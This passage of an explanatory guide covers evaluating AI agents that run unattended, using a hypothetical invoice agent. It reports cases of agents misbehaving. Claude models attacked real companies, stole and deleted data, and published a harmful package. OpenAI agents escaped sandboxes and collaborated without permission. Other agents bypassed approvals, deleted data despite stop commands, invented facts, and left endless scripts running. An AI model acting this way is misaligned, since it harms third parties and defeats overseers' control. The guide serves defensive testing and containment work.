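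The harness seems to affect scores a great deal. By late May 2026, Zhang and colleagues had published scores for the same 153 tasks in Hermes Agent, another open-source harness, using the original scoring rules. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 33.3% to 56.9%, Haiku 4.5 from 18.3% to 30.1%, and GPT-5.4 from 6.5% to 25.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had not been tested in OpenClaw, scored highest at 61.4%. The gap between Sonnet 4.6's scores on ClawBench and WebArena-Verified shrank from 33 percentage points to fewer than 10. Both rounds used live websites, so realism cannot explain the part of the gap that disappeared. Changes to the sites between rounds may explain some of the improvement, but such large increases in all three retested models suggest that the harness was the main cause.

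Anti-bot defences are harder to classify, because they are a real part of a live website but have little to do with an agent's skill at ordering food. They affected 8 of the 26 failures the team examined. If the same share held for all of Sonnet 4.6's 102 failures in OpenClaw, they would account for about 31 tasks, or 20 percentage points of the score. The sample is small and some of those runs would have failed for other reasons, so this is a rough upper estimate. Whether such failures should count depends on the deployment. The invoice agent might see a CAPTCHA every night if it uses the bank's public website, but will never see one if it pays through a service the bank provides for software.

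The scoring rule can shift the result just as much. Zhang and colleagues have since added a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms. For each task, software checks whether the agent's final request has the right form, then a judge model checks whether its contents fulfil the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 led in May 2026, with a correctly formed request in 54.6% of tasks. According to the project's leaderboard, it scored 44.6% with a lenient judge, which accepts anything that does not contradict the instruction, and 24.6% with a strict one, which rejects ambiguous cases.

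To isolate the effect of realism, a team would need to run the same tasks on a live site and a copy, with the same model, harness and scoring. None of these comparisons does that. A developer could do it for the invoice agent by giving it the same fourteen invoices on the simulated bank and the real one, and blocking the first payment in both. Any consistent difference over repeated runs would then come from the bank.

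### The same model in different harnesses

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, studied how the harness affects performance on office work. They tested six models in four commercial agent products on 94 tasks from seven companies. The agents worked in sandboxes rather than on live systems, but the requests came from real work and kept their original gaps and ambiguities. In one task, the agent must choose six internship candidates from 24 CVs, and its choices are scored against the company's actual interview invitations. In another, it must find the cheapest set of components among 2,000 circuit boards while meeting requirements that the customer only implied.

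Lu and colleagues tested 14 of the 24 possible combinations. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give six professional fields equal weight.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.41 | 53.45 | 61.31 | 61.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.78 | – | 49.92 | – |
| GLM-5 | 48.70 | 49.85 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.90 | 43.09 | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.89 | – | – | – |
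| GPT-5.2 | 39.47 | 47.59 | 54.91 | – |

Opus 4.6 scored 11 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code, while GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher in GitHub Copilot than in Claude Code. The other three models with scores in more than one harness barely changed. Because the harness's effect depends on the model, a team can't apply a standard correction for it. The effect also depends on the type of work, as Opus 4.6 did almost as well on procurement in Codex as in Claude Code (79 against 83) but far worse on finance (46 against 70).

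Lu and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness matters as much as the choice of model. That is slightly too strong, since the models' scores in Claude Code differ by up to 25 points, and no model's score varies by that much between harnesses. They repeated the tests for only one combination, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, where the standard deviation over three runs was 1.8 points. The differences of 11 and 15 points are too large to dismiss as chance, but those of one or two points mean little.

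Smaller changes to a harness can also affect results. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two configurations of one coding harness. One shortened old tool results as the model's context filled up, and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model was the same in both configurations, but its success rate on the tasks differed. If the invoice agent's developer changes how the harness stores old messages, the earlier end-to-end results may no longer apply, even if the model and the prompt stay the same.

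AlphaEval also found that when conflicting requirements left a procurement problem with no solution, most of the agents' responses presented a "best effort" answer instead of explaining that no solution existed. This behavior would be dangerous in accounting, where an agent would pay an invoice against the most similar order when none matched. Tests that use only invoices with a correct match would not reveal the problem.

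### How quickly scores go out of date

Test scores for agents go out of date quickly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, more than sixteen times the top score 13 months earlier. It reported about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

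The ClawBench and AlphaEval scores come from models that were current in spring 2026 or earlier, running in particular harnesses, so they aren't a reliable estimate of what the strongest agents can do at the end of the year. The faults in the tests are likely to last longer, because a judge that copies the human example too closely, or a block that triggers on a draft order, would mislead a team in the same way with a newer model.

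### Long tasks in the real world

Even recent benchmark scores can mislead. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that they can both overstate and understate what agents can do. Scores can overstate ability because benchmarks need tasks that researchers can specify precisely and score automatically. These tasks leave out much of the disorder of real work, and developers can train models on tasks of this kind, so scores rise faster than general ability. Scores can also understate ability because researchers who run hundreds of tasks can afford only a limited budget for each. They also cannot step in when an agent meets a CAPTCHA, so the agent fails a task it could otherwise have completed.

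Their alternative is an "open-world evaluation", in which a team gives an agent one long task, or a few, in a real setting, helps it past incidental obstacles, records the help, and studies the logs in detail. Several earlier projects fit this description at least in part. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent lost money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit each week, but journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded it to give everything away. In AI Village, which gives several agents their own computers and open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

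Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Other researchers had already tested whether agents can write code, so the team was more interested in the other steps, such as signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and dealing with its reviewers. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw on a virtual Mac, with accounts at Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Preparation took about eight hours of staff time and $50, and included two rehearsals that did not involve Apple.

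An agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple within 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to approve it. The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to check every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent began delegating these checks to smaller helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. A simulated review that approved the app immediately would have put the total cost at about $25.

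People intervened five times. Four interventions resulted from Apple's rules or faults in the set-up. For example, Apple does not let software approve a two-factor login, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a manual restart. The only avoidable intervention happened because the agent couldn't find login details that the team had already given it.

The agent's other significant error was inventing a contact number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team noticed the invented number only when they reviewed the logs. They had told the agent it was being evaluated so that it would know which kinds of help it could request, and they suspect this may have made a fictional number seem acceptable. The finished app also had a sound switch that did nothing. A test that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed these problems.

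One run is a tiny sample. Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat such an experiment exactly, that it cannot rank two models, and that human help makes it harder to say what the agent achieved alone. They argue that one success is enough for their purpose, which is to learn what agents can do under good conditions as an early warning of what may soon become common. This argument is convincing for the App Store, because a spammer can tolerate many failures if a submission costs $25, and because the team informed Apple four weeks before publishing. It would not help a company that is about to deploy the invoice agent, because an agent that performs well one night may still pay many invoices twice.

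Another weakness is that researchers who run only one task can easily pick one that makes agents look good or bad. Apple's reviewers raised no objections to the breathing app, so the experiment did not test how the agent would handle a rejection, which might have been the hardest part. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers specify exactly what they are measuring and publish the logs. They point to an earlier experiment in which Claude wrote a C compiler, which turns C code into a program a computer can run. Observers disagreed sharply about the result because it was impressive as a long stretch of independent work but much less so as software for people to use. CRUX plans a new experiment every one to two months, in areas including AI research, governance and physical tasks, which should make the choice of any single task less important.

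## What changes when nobody watches the run

In the App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, people had to approve a login and restart a crashed harness. An unattended run has nobody to do either. A test with a person at the keyboard measures the agent and the person together, so its result may not hold for the agent alone.

### What the person supplies

Suppose a developer watches the invoice agent during a test. She clicks "allow" when the harness asks whether it may write to the accounting database, and she tells the agent which of two suppliers called Weber an invoice comes from. She restarts the browser when it freezes. She notices that the agent has been rereading the same attachment for ten minutes, and she closes a payment form when she sees a wrong amount in it. She will probably say later that the agent processed all fourteen invoices, even though it had her help.

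If the agent got 96 of 100 attended nights right, and the developer did something on 11 of those 96, its success rate without her would be between 85% and 96%, assuming she never made a night worse. It would be 85% if the agent needed her help on all 11 nights, and 96% if it needed her help on none of them. To calculate this range, she needs a record of everything she did, including each click on "allow".

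Researchers can overlook this help too. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran in OpenClaw for two weeks with their own machines and chat accounts, while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. OpenClaw can start an agent without a person, either at set times or by prompting it every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. Both methods were unreliable, and scheduled tasks often failed to start. Someone then had to notice and restart the job, or tell the agent to check its email. Two agents once seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages.

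### One night with the invoice agent

The schedule starts the invoice agent at 01:00 under a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. The developer tested the agent under her own account, which can open the folder of older purchase orders. The service account can't, so the agent finds no order for five valid invoices and flags them all. A service account with too many rights is more dangerous, because the agent could overwrite supplier records it could only read during the test. To catch both faults, the developer has to launch the test from the schedule and have a script list everything the account can read and change.

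At 01:10 the agent reaches an invoice for €12,000, and company rules require approval for payments above €10,000. The harness displays an approval request, but nobody is in the office to answer it. If the harness waits for an answer, it also holds up the other invoices. If automatic approval is on, the rule has no effect. If the harness refuses the payment, the agent may try to get around the rule, for example by splitting the invoice into two payments of €6,000. The developer can test this by putting such an invoice in the mailbox and leaving the request unanswered. The agent should leave that invoice for the staff and process the rest.

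To respond sensibly, the harness must detect whether anyone is there. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists 30 design decisions, based mainly on a harness he built. One rule is that work counts as watched only if the message that started it is marked as typed by a person. *KAPPA* (2026), which describes agents that check the proofs in statistics papers, instead fixes all permissions in advance. The agents may run only the project's own scripts. After each session, a program counts the refused commands and stops the work if any of them should have been allowed. This check is worth copying because an agent that cannot use a tool it needs may produce a poorer result without reporting an error.

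During an unattended overnight run, the agent's mailbox login may expire by 02:00, when nobody is there to renew it. In an attended test, the developer would confirm a code on her phone and soon forget about it. A twenty-minute test that begins just after sign-in ends before the login expires. To test this case, she can shorten the login's lifetime on the test account to five minutes, then check that the agent reports a failed login rather than an empty mailbox.

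Next, the model provider rejects a request because the company has reached its usage limit. Retries can multiply if several layers of software each retry. If the network library tries three times, the harness five times and the agent four times, one failed request becomes 60 (3 × 5 × 4). The control program in *KAPPA* can read the reset time from the provider's message, sleep until then and continue. That would work for the invoice agent only if it woke before the bank's deadline for same-day payments. A simulated provider that returns a limit message would let the developer count the retries and see when the agent resumes.

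As the night goes on, the conversation grows to more text than the model can handle, so the harness replaces the older messages with a summary. The summary omits an instruction not to pay into a supplier's bank account if the supplier changed it within the past 30 days. Joshi recommends reloading rules from their original source after each summary. To test whether the agent still follows the rule after a summary, the developer can send it sixty invoices instead of fourteen, with a changed bank account in both the second and the last. If the agent catches only the change in the second invoice, the summary probably caused it to miss the other.

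Suppose the machine restarts at 03:00 to install an update, after the bank has accepted a payment but before the harness has saved the reply. When the agent resumes, it finds an invoice with no recorded payment and pays it again. Joshi's harness logs every action with outside effects before carrying it out. After a restart, the log shows that a payment may have gone through, and the agent can check with the bank before trying again. To test recovery, the developer should stop the process before the request, between the request and the saved reply, and after the reply is saved, and confirm that the bank has exactly one payment each time.

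An unattended agent can get stuck in an email loop with an automatic responder. It might email a supplier about a mismatch, receive an automatic thank-you, answer it, and receive another. A test mailbox that replies to every message would expose this loop.

Sometimes the agent stops too soon, after ten invoices, and reports that it has finished. The harness described in *Prime Agent* (2026) offers two ways to end long tasks. The agent can declare the goal complete, or the harness can test a stated condition after each turn and make the agent continue if the test fails. For the invoice agent, the condition could be that every message has either a payment or a flag.

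An agent told to wait for the bank's confirmation file may also finish too early because it wrongly decides that the file has arrived. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor something over time, includes 20 tasks in which the awaited event never happens. The agent passes only if it is still working or watching when the simulation ends. These tasks matter because an agent can pass some of the others just by announcing the event late. The benchmark's ordinary tasks are designed to take no more than ten minutes, so a good score is weak evidence that an agent can wait until morning. To test that, the developer can withhold the confirmation file for a whole night.

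At 07:00 the accounts staff find no report. They may assume there were no invoices, but the agent could have crashed at 01:05 or never started. Joshi argues that a harness must record exactly one reason for the end of each piece of work, because otherwise a run that finished looks the same as one that stopped early. When he applied his 30-item checklist to his own harness, it passed 11 items and failed 14, and he left 5 untested. It failed the item on endings, and in one case it had stored a truncated reply as if it were complete. The developer can test for this problem by killing the agent at 01:05 and seeing how long the staff take to notice.

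### Ten weeks of research by one agent

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a research project lasting about ten weeks, in which one agent had to improve a neural network for recognising images. The agent proposed a change, edited the code, submitted a training job to a shared computing cluster, read the result, and kept or reversed the change. It submitted about 150 jobs, which used 2,400 hours of GPU time. The typical job took two and a half hours and the longest took six days. Queueing and training took up about 90% of the ten weeks.

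Several early failures involved waiting for submitted jobs. The agent sometimes submitted a job and treated its work as finished without waiting for the result. It also mistook queued jobs for running ones and drew false conclusions about their results. Twice it tried to train a network on the login machine, a shared computer meant only for submitting jobs, although its instructions forbade this.

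To fix the first problem, Safdar and Saadeldin told the agent to end its turn immediately after submitting a job. This was almost what it had been doing wrong, but now a small script watched the job's log and prompted the agent again when the job ended. Without that prompt, ending the turn early would stop the run. The script may have a weakness, since it looks for a particular marker in the log. A job that died before writing the marker could leave the agent waiting indefinitely, so an unattended test should include a job that fails this way.

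The other fixes also relied on software. A small program reduced the cluster's status messages to "queued", "running" or "finished", and another blocked training commands on the login machine.

The agent also failed to notice when it had stopped making progress. Of its first 13 experiments, 9 improved the network. Only 6 of the next 29 did, by an average of 0.17 percentage points, yet it kept proposing similar changes. The researchers restored progress by giving it access to published papers and allowing more changes to the code. In the last phase, the agent wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different design, then proposed another small variation. An alarm triggered only by inactivity would have missed both stalls. The invoice agent's monitor should therefore count the invoices the agent has handled, not its tool calls.

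Safdar and Saadeldin say the agent worked with limited human intervention. Their record lists nine interventions, including the initial instructions and the decision to stop. But they also spent one to two hours a day during active periods watching for failures and unblocking the agent. If all ten weeks were active, that comes to 70 to 140 hours. The run was therefore partly attended, and the agent might not have completed it without that help.

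One case like this is good evidence that a failure can happen, and it gives other developers something specific to test for. It can't show how often the failure occurs or whether the fixes would work elsewhere, and the researchers say they don't know how much a second run would differ. A single good overnight session, like the single App Store run, is weak evidence that an agent is ready to deploy, and weaker still if a developer picked it out of hundreds.

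### A conversation that lasted nine days

After the false alarm about two agents stuck in conversation, Shapira and colleagues tried to cause a real loop. Someone other than the agents' owner made four attempts:

1. The tester asked an agent called Ash to look for changed files until there were no more. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
2. The tester asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor the same file. Ash started two background scripts that would run forever, and reported that the set-up was complete.
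3. Ash began a conversation with another agent, Flux, about their recent projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the exchange after about six minutes.
4. The tester told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

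In the fourth attempt, the agents were following an instruction that had no end, so that attempt doesn't show that agents often fall into loops by themselves. The second attempt is more worrying because the request was fairly ordinary. When the tester asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left the existing scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

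The nine-day conversation used only about 6,700 tokens a day, so a daily spending limit might never have stopped it. A limit on elapsed time or the number of replies would have stopped it. Neither limit would necessarily stop Ash's scripts, which kept running after the agent had moved on. Flux had also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. After an unattended test, the developer should compare the machine's running processes and scheduled jobs with a list from before the run.

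### How failures differ at low and high autonomy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for patterns across 695 publicly reported incidents. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases for agent products, an "agentic" label, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure in the interaction between the agent and people.

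Two researchers read 200 incidents and described what went wrong in each. The team grouped these descriptions into types of failure, which it revised over more than sixteen rounds. An incident could involve several types. The two researchers then coded 139 incidents independently and agreed well. They also sorted incidents by autonomy, which was low if a person took part in each thing the agent did and high if the agent took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or observed. There were 453 incidents at low autonomy and 242 at high.

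| Failure mode | Low | High | Example at low autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | 63 | 25 | Chatbots claim to be licensed therapists | A bot's comments pass as a person's for a week |
| Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 | A chatbot attributes invented articles to a newspaper | A coding tool allegedly copies code without its licence |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | A smart speaker sends out a private conversation | The user can't see which files a clean-up removes |
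| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | The owner can't stop loud music from his phone | An agent deletes a database despite a ban on changes |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | A photo editor lightens a student's skin | An agent asked to find cheap eggs buys them |
| Undetected failure | 114 | 38 | A consultancy's report contains invented research | More than 170 apps go live with a faulty access check |
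| No time to intervene | 6 | 54 | A phone announces a false sports result | An agent deletes a database and its backups in nine seconds |
| Failed intervention | 25 | 17 | A chatbot continues sexual advances after rejection | An agent keeps deleting emails after stop commands |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | A false accusation returns three days after removal | An agent deletes a drive, and most of it is lost |
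| Gradual drift | 43 | 13 | A chatbot starts using names it has inferred | A shop agent is talked into giving stock away |
| Overextended authority | 16 | 28 | An assistant reveals code that has since become private | An agent uses an engineer's rights to skip a second sign-off |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | A teenager becomes attached to a chatbot | A driver stops supervising his car |

All 12 failure modes occur at both low and high autonomy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of its failures without removing them. At low autonomy the failure is usually something the agent says, while at high autonomy it is more often something the agent has already done.

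The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the collection suggests. The researchers derived the failure modes mainly from low-autonomy incidents, which makes it less surprising that the rest required no new ones. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so it is hard to separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of newer products. When the researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, although none of the 23 needed a new category.

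The counts come from news reports and public databases, so they don't measure how common each failure is in use. There was no time to intervene in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with about 1% of the others.

A run in this study could also be rated highly autonomous while someone was watching it. The user whose agent kept deleting her emails saw it happening and sent repeated stop commands from her phone. She had to run to her computer to end the process, and by then she had lost more than 200 messages. Nobody is there to step in during an unattended run, so the invoice agent's developer has to rely on limits that take effect before a payment and on ways to reverse one afterwards.

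### Controls that lapse when the mode changes

Developers often add an approval step to prevent such incidents. Wang and colleagues identify several ways it can fail. The agent may skip the step, the step may not cover the one dangerous operation, or the person may approve everything out of habit. An agent can also inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to be checked. Amazon's coding agent Kiro received an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule that two people must approve a change to a live system. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

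Switching to unattended mode can accidentally remove an approval step. Suppose the invoice agent's developer puts the €10,000 check in the window that displays each payment. The nightly schedule calls the payment function directly without opening that window, so the check never runs, even though every attended test would still pass.

In 123 of their 157 open-source projects (78.3%), Dai and colleagues found an action that the software checks in interactive use but that seemed reachable through another route, such as an automatic mode, a set-up script or a run without a user interface. They present these paths as matters for review, not confirmed vulnerabilities, and some may well be safe. Of the 123 projects, 114 had approval controls somewhere, but those controls may not cover the second route. Only 84 had a sandbox or similar isolation, which can limit the damage when nobody is there to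 approve actions.

Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the action or asset it protects rather than to one interface. In the invoice agent, the payment function would reject any amount above €10,000 without a recorded approval. The developer would then submit the same €12,000 bill through the window, the command line and the nightly schedule, expecting it to be rejected each time. She should also remove the check and confirm that the test fails. If the test still passes, either something else is blocking the payment or the test isn't checking what she intended.

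### How to test an unattended run

The following procedure works best on a sealed machine or a staging copy first, where a mistake costs nothing.

1. **Use the real launch path.** Let the nightly schedule start the agent, with the account, settings and version that it will use in deployment. Starting it by hand from a developer's machine skips the permissions and settings most likely to differ.

2. **Remove the operator.** Nobody answers questions, approves actions or refreshes a login. If the first runs need an observer for safety, she should have a screen she can only read and a way to stop the run. If she has to use it, the run counts as a failure.

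3. **Run for the full intended duration.** An agent that works for six hours a night needs a six-hour test, preferably with as many invoices as the busiest night of the month. For an agent that keeps its memory from one night to the next, several consecutive nights are better than several fresh starts.

4. **Interrupt the run and let it resume.** Stop the agent during a payment, while it is waiting, and just after the harness has summarised its context. Then restart it in the way the real machine would, and check for repeated, missing and half-finished work.

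5. **Set limits on time and spending, and test them.** *Prime Agent* describes limits on turns, tokens and elapsed time, with the use of any helper agents included in the total. A limit that leaves out helpers is easy to exceed. Joshi warns that one path through the code may skip the step counter, so that the agent never reaches its limit. The developer can set the time limit to two minutes and the spending limit to €0.50 in separate runs, and see whether each stops the agent. She should also check what the agent leaves behind when it stops halfway through.

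6. **Check that alarms reach someone.** Make the agent crash, stall and fail to start, each on a different night. The alarm should come from a separate machine that expects a message by a certain time, since a crashed agent can't report its own crash. It has to reach a particular person who knows how to stop the agent and has the access to do so. The developer should measure how long that person takes to respond at 03:00 on a Sunday, because the agent can go on making payments until then.

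## Setting the scope and containing the run

Before an agent runs unattended, its developer has to set the run's scope and contain the run. The scope is a written statement of which systems, data and actions the agent may use. Containment is the technical limits that keep the agent within that scope even if it tries to leave. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents in their tests had targeted people or companies that had no part in the test. Gaps in the scope or containment contributed in every case.

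### Writing the scope

A good scope fits on one page and lets a stranger decide whether a particular action broke it. The developer can write one in seven steps:

1. List the systems the agent may use, by exact address, and rule out everything else. "The accounting system" is too vague if the company has both a live database and a staging copy.
2. Name the agent's accounts and what each may read and change. Forbid the agent to use any other login it comes across, such as a password in an old email.
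3. Describe the data it will see and where that data may go. Unless the model runs on the company's own machines, everything the agent reads also goes to the model's provider.
4. Sort its actions by whether someone can undo them.
5. Set limits on time, spending and the number of actions.
6. Write down what ends the run early.
7. Name one person who will respond if something goes wrong, and a deputy.

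Sorting the actions takes the most thought, because whether one can be undone depends on where and when it happens. If the agent deletes a supplier record on a staging copy, the developer may be able to restore last night's version, but on the live database the loss may be permanent. A scheduled payment can be cancelled until the bank sends it at 06:00, while a sent email or data that has left the company can't be recalled. The agent can freely take any action that the developer can reverse by restoring a copy. If an action can only be undone before a deadline, the developer should cap how many times the agent can take it and assign someone to check the results in time. Permanent actions should be impossible during the test unless they are what the developer wants to test.

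The scope also has to specify what the agent should do when it cannot finish a task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark in that incident, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These unsolved tasks were about a fifth of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed after they started collaborating without permission.

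Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models to confirm beforehand that every challenge has a solution. The invoice agent's developer can't do the same, because real mailboxes contain bills with no matching order. She should state in the agent's instructions that flagging such a bill is a correct result, so that the agent has no reason to search for the order in systems outside its scope.

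Suppose the invoice agent has done well on a staging copy, and the developer now wants five nights with the real bank, where undocumented rules might cause trouble. The bank lets one account prepare payments and another release them. Her scope might look like this:

| Part of the scope | Invoice agent, five nights |
|---|---|
| Systems | A test mailbox, staging copies of the ordering system and accounting database, one folder on the test machine, the bank's payment service |
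| Accounts | One new service account that expires after the fifth night and can prepare payments at the bank but not release them |
| Data | Copies of 14 real invoices a night, with test addresses in place of the suppliers' email addresses |
| Free actions | Read messages and orders, save attachments, record payments and flags in the staging database |
| Limited actions | Prepare payments at the bank: at most 20 a night, €10,000 each and €60,000 in total |
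| Prohibited actions | Release a payment, change a supplier's details, delete anything, email anyone except the test address for the accounts staff |
| Time and spending | 01:00 to 04:00, €10 a night in model fees |
| Stop conditions | A connection to an unlisted address, an attempt at a prohibited action, two payments for one invoice, 20 minutes without progress |
| Person who responds | The developer, by phone, or a named colleague if she doesn't answer within five minutes; either can stop the run without asking anyone |

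The agent also needs to know its limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that every prompt state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because the second sentence only describes the machine. If that description is wrong, the agent has to guess why it can reach the internet, and it has no instruction to stop. The first sentence still applies if somebody has set up the network incorrectly. It also suits an end-to-end test because the developer can leave it in the prompt after deployment. She would have to remove a sentence about a simulation, which would make the deployed agent slightly different from the one she tested.

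### Turning the scope into technical limits

An agent can misread an instruction, lose it when the harness summarises a long conversation, or ignore it. Each prohibition in the scope therefore needs a technical limit that enforces it.

The agent's accounts should exist only for the test and have only the permissions it needs. If the invoice agent borrows the developer's login, it can do everything she can, and the bank's records won't show which of them acted. The developer should also remove other people's passwords and access keys from the machine. Anthropic recommends keeping even the key to the model's service outside the agent's environment.

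The developer should start with no network access and add addresses to an allowlist one at a time. She also has to find out what each permitted system can reach. OpenAI (2026) explained in an update to its first disclosure that the test environment in its July incident had no direct internet access. But agents could install software through an internal service that did have a connection, and they got out through a flaw in that service. Similarly, if the staging copy of the ordering system still emails suppliers whenever an order changes, the invoice agent can contact real people without leaving its permitted systems.

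Testing on copied data protects the originals from damage, but the agent can still disclose the information in the copies. A copied invoice has the same bank details as the real one, so the developer should replace any real details the test doesn't need.

Blocking the final action, as ClawBench does, can confuse an agent that later looks for the result. The developer can avoid this problem by letting the invoice agent prepare payments but not release them. When the agent checks the bank, it finds its payment waiting for release, much as it would in normal use. However, the accounts staff are paying the same invoices by hand and might release the agent's duplicates. The developer can guard against that by using a spare company account with no money and no overdraft.

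The stop has to work independently of the agent, its harness and its machine. For the invoice agent, a program on another computer could disable the service account at the bank and cut the test machine's network connection. Ending the conversation with the model isn't enough, because background scripts may keep running. If the program loses contact with the test machine, it should still cut that machine's network connection.

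### Checking containment from inside

The permissions and network rules in effect often differ from those shown on the settings page. Before each run, the nightly schedule should start a short script that tries both actions the scope allows and actions it forbids. The script should run on the agent's machine, under the agent's account.

| The script tries to | Result needed to start the agent |
|---|---|
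| Open each system in the scope | Success |
| Contact a web server that the company owns outside its network | Failure |
| Look up the address of an unlisted website | Failure |
| Open the live ordering system and accounting database | Failure |
| Read a colleague's folder | Failure |
| Change a test supplier's bank details | Failure |
| Release a one-cent payment to the company itself | Refusal by the bank |
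| Email an outside address that the developer owns | No message arrives |

The outside targets all belong to the company or the developer, so a gap in containment won't affect anyone else during the check. The developer should try the same connections from an ordinary office computer to make sure they didn't fail just because the web server was down. She should also trigger the stop and time how long it takes. If any result is wrong, the script should block the scheduled run.

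A repair should be checked because it may leave another way out. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that its agents had misused, then resumed testing. By July 8, the agents had found another way to the internet through the rebuilt service.

A script can try only the routes its author thought of, so Anthropic also recommends asking the model under test to find gaps. The model first studies the configuration, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wrote this guidance for partners who run hacking tests on models with reduced safeguards. For an invoice agent with its normal safeguards, asking a model to review the configuration is probably enough.

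### How four Anthropic tests reached real companies

Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine on a test network to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such exercises that went wrong, and Anthropic later found a fourth case. All used environments from one outside partner, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* identifies as the security company Irregular.

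In all four, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The prompt didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise, and it didn't limit where Claude could search for the flag. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew they were connected.

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
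| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran, then got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the system was real |

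Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for somebody to step in. Nobody did, because Anthropic generally waited until such tests had finished and then reviewed only a sample of the transcripts. It began a full search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents within a day, the earliest from April. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

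Those three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1% of the runs would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06). Sampling can estimate how often common mistakes occur, but it is a poor way to catch a rare and serious one. A simple rule that raised an alarm at the first connection to an outside address could have been applied to every run, and could have ended each of the six before it reached a company.

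The search also missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, though a search built around known cases may be worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

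The tests were badly designed. The prompts made a false claim about the network and set no limits that would still apply if it was wrong. Nobody checked from inside the environment that it was sealed. A fictional company shared its name with a real website. In at least two of the incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and began looking elsewhere, and in another it had no working way to abort. An invoice test could easily repeat most of these mistakes. For example, it might use an invented supplier called Weber & Sohn whose web address belongs to a real firm.

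### Faulty test or faulty model

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. On this reading, Claude attacked real companies because the prompt misled it into thinking they were part of the exercise. The evidence was largely Claude's own written reasoning, in which it repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

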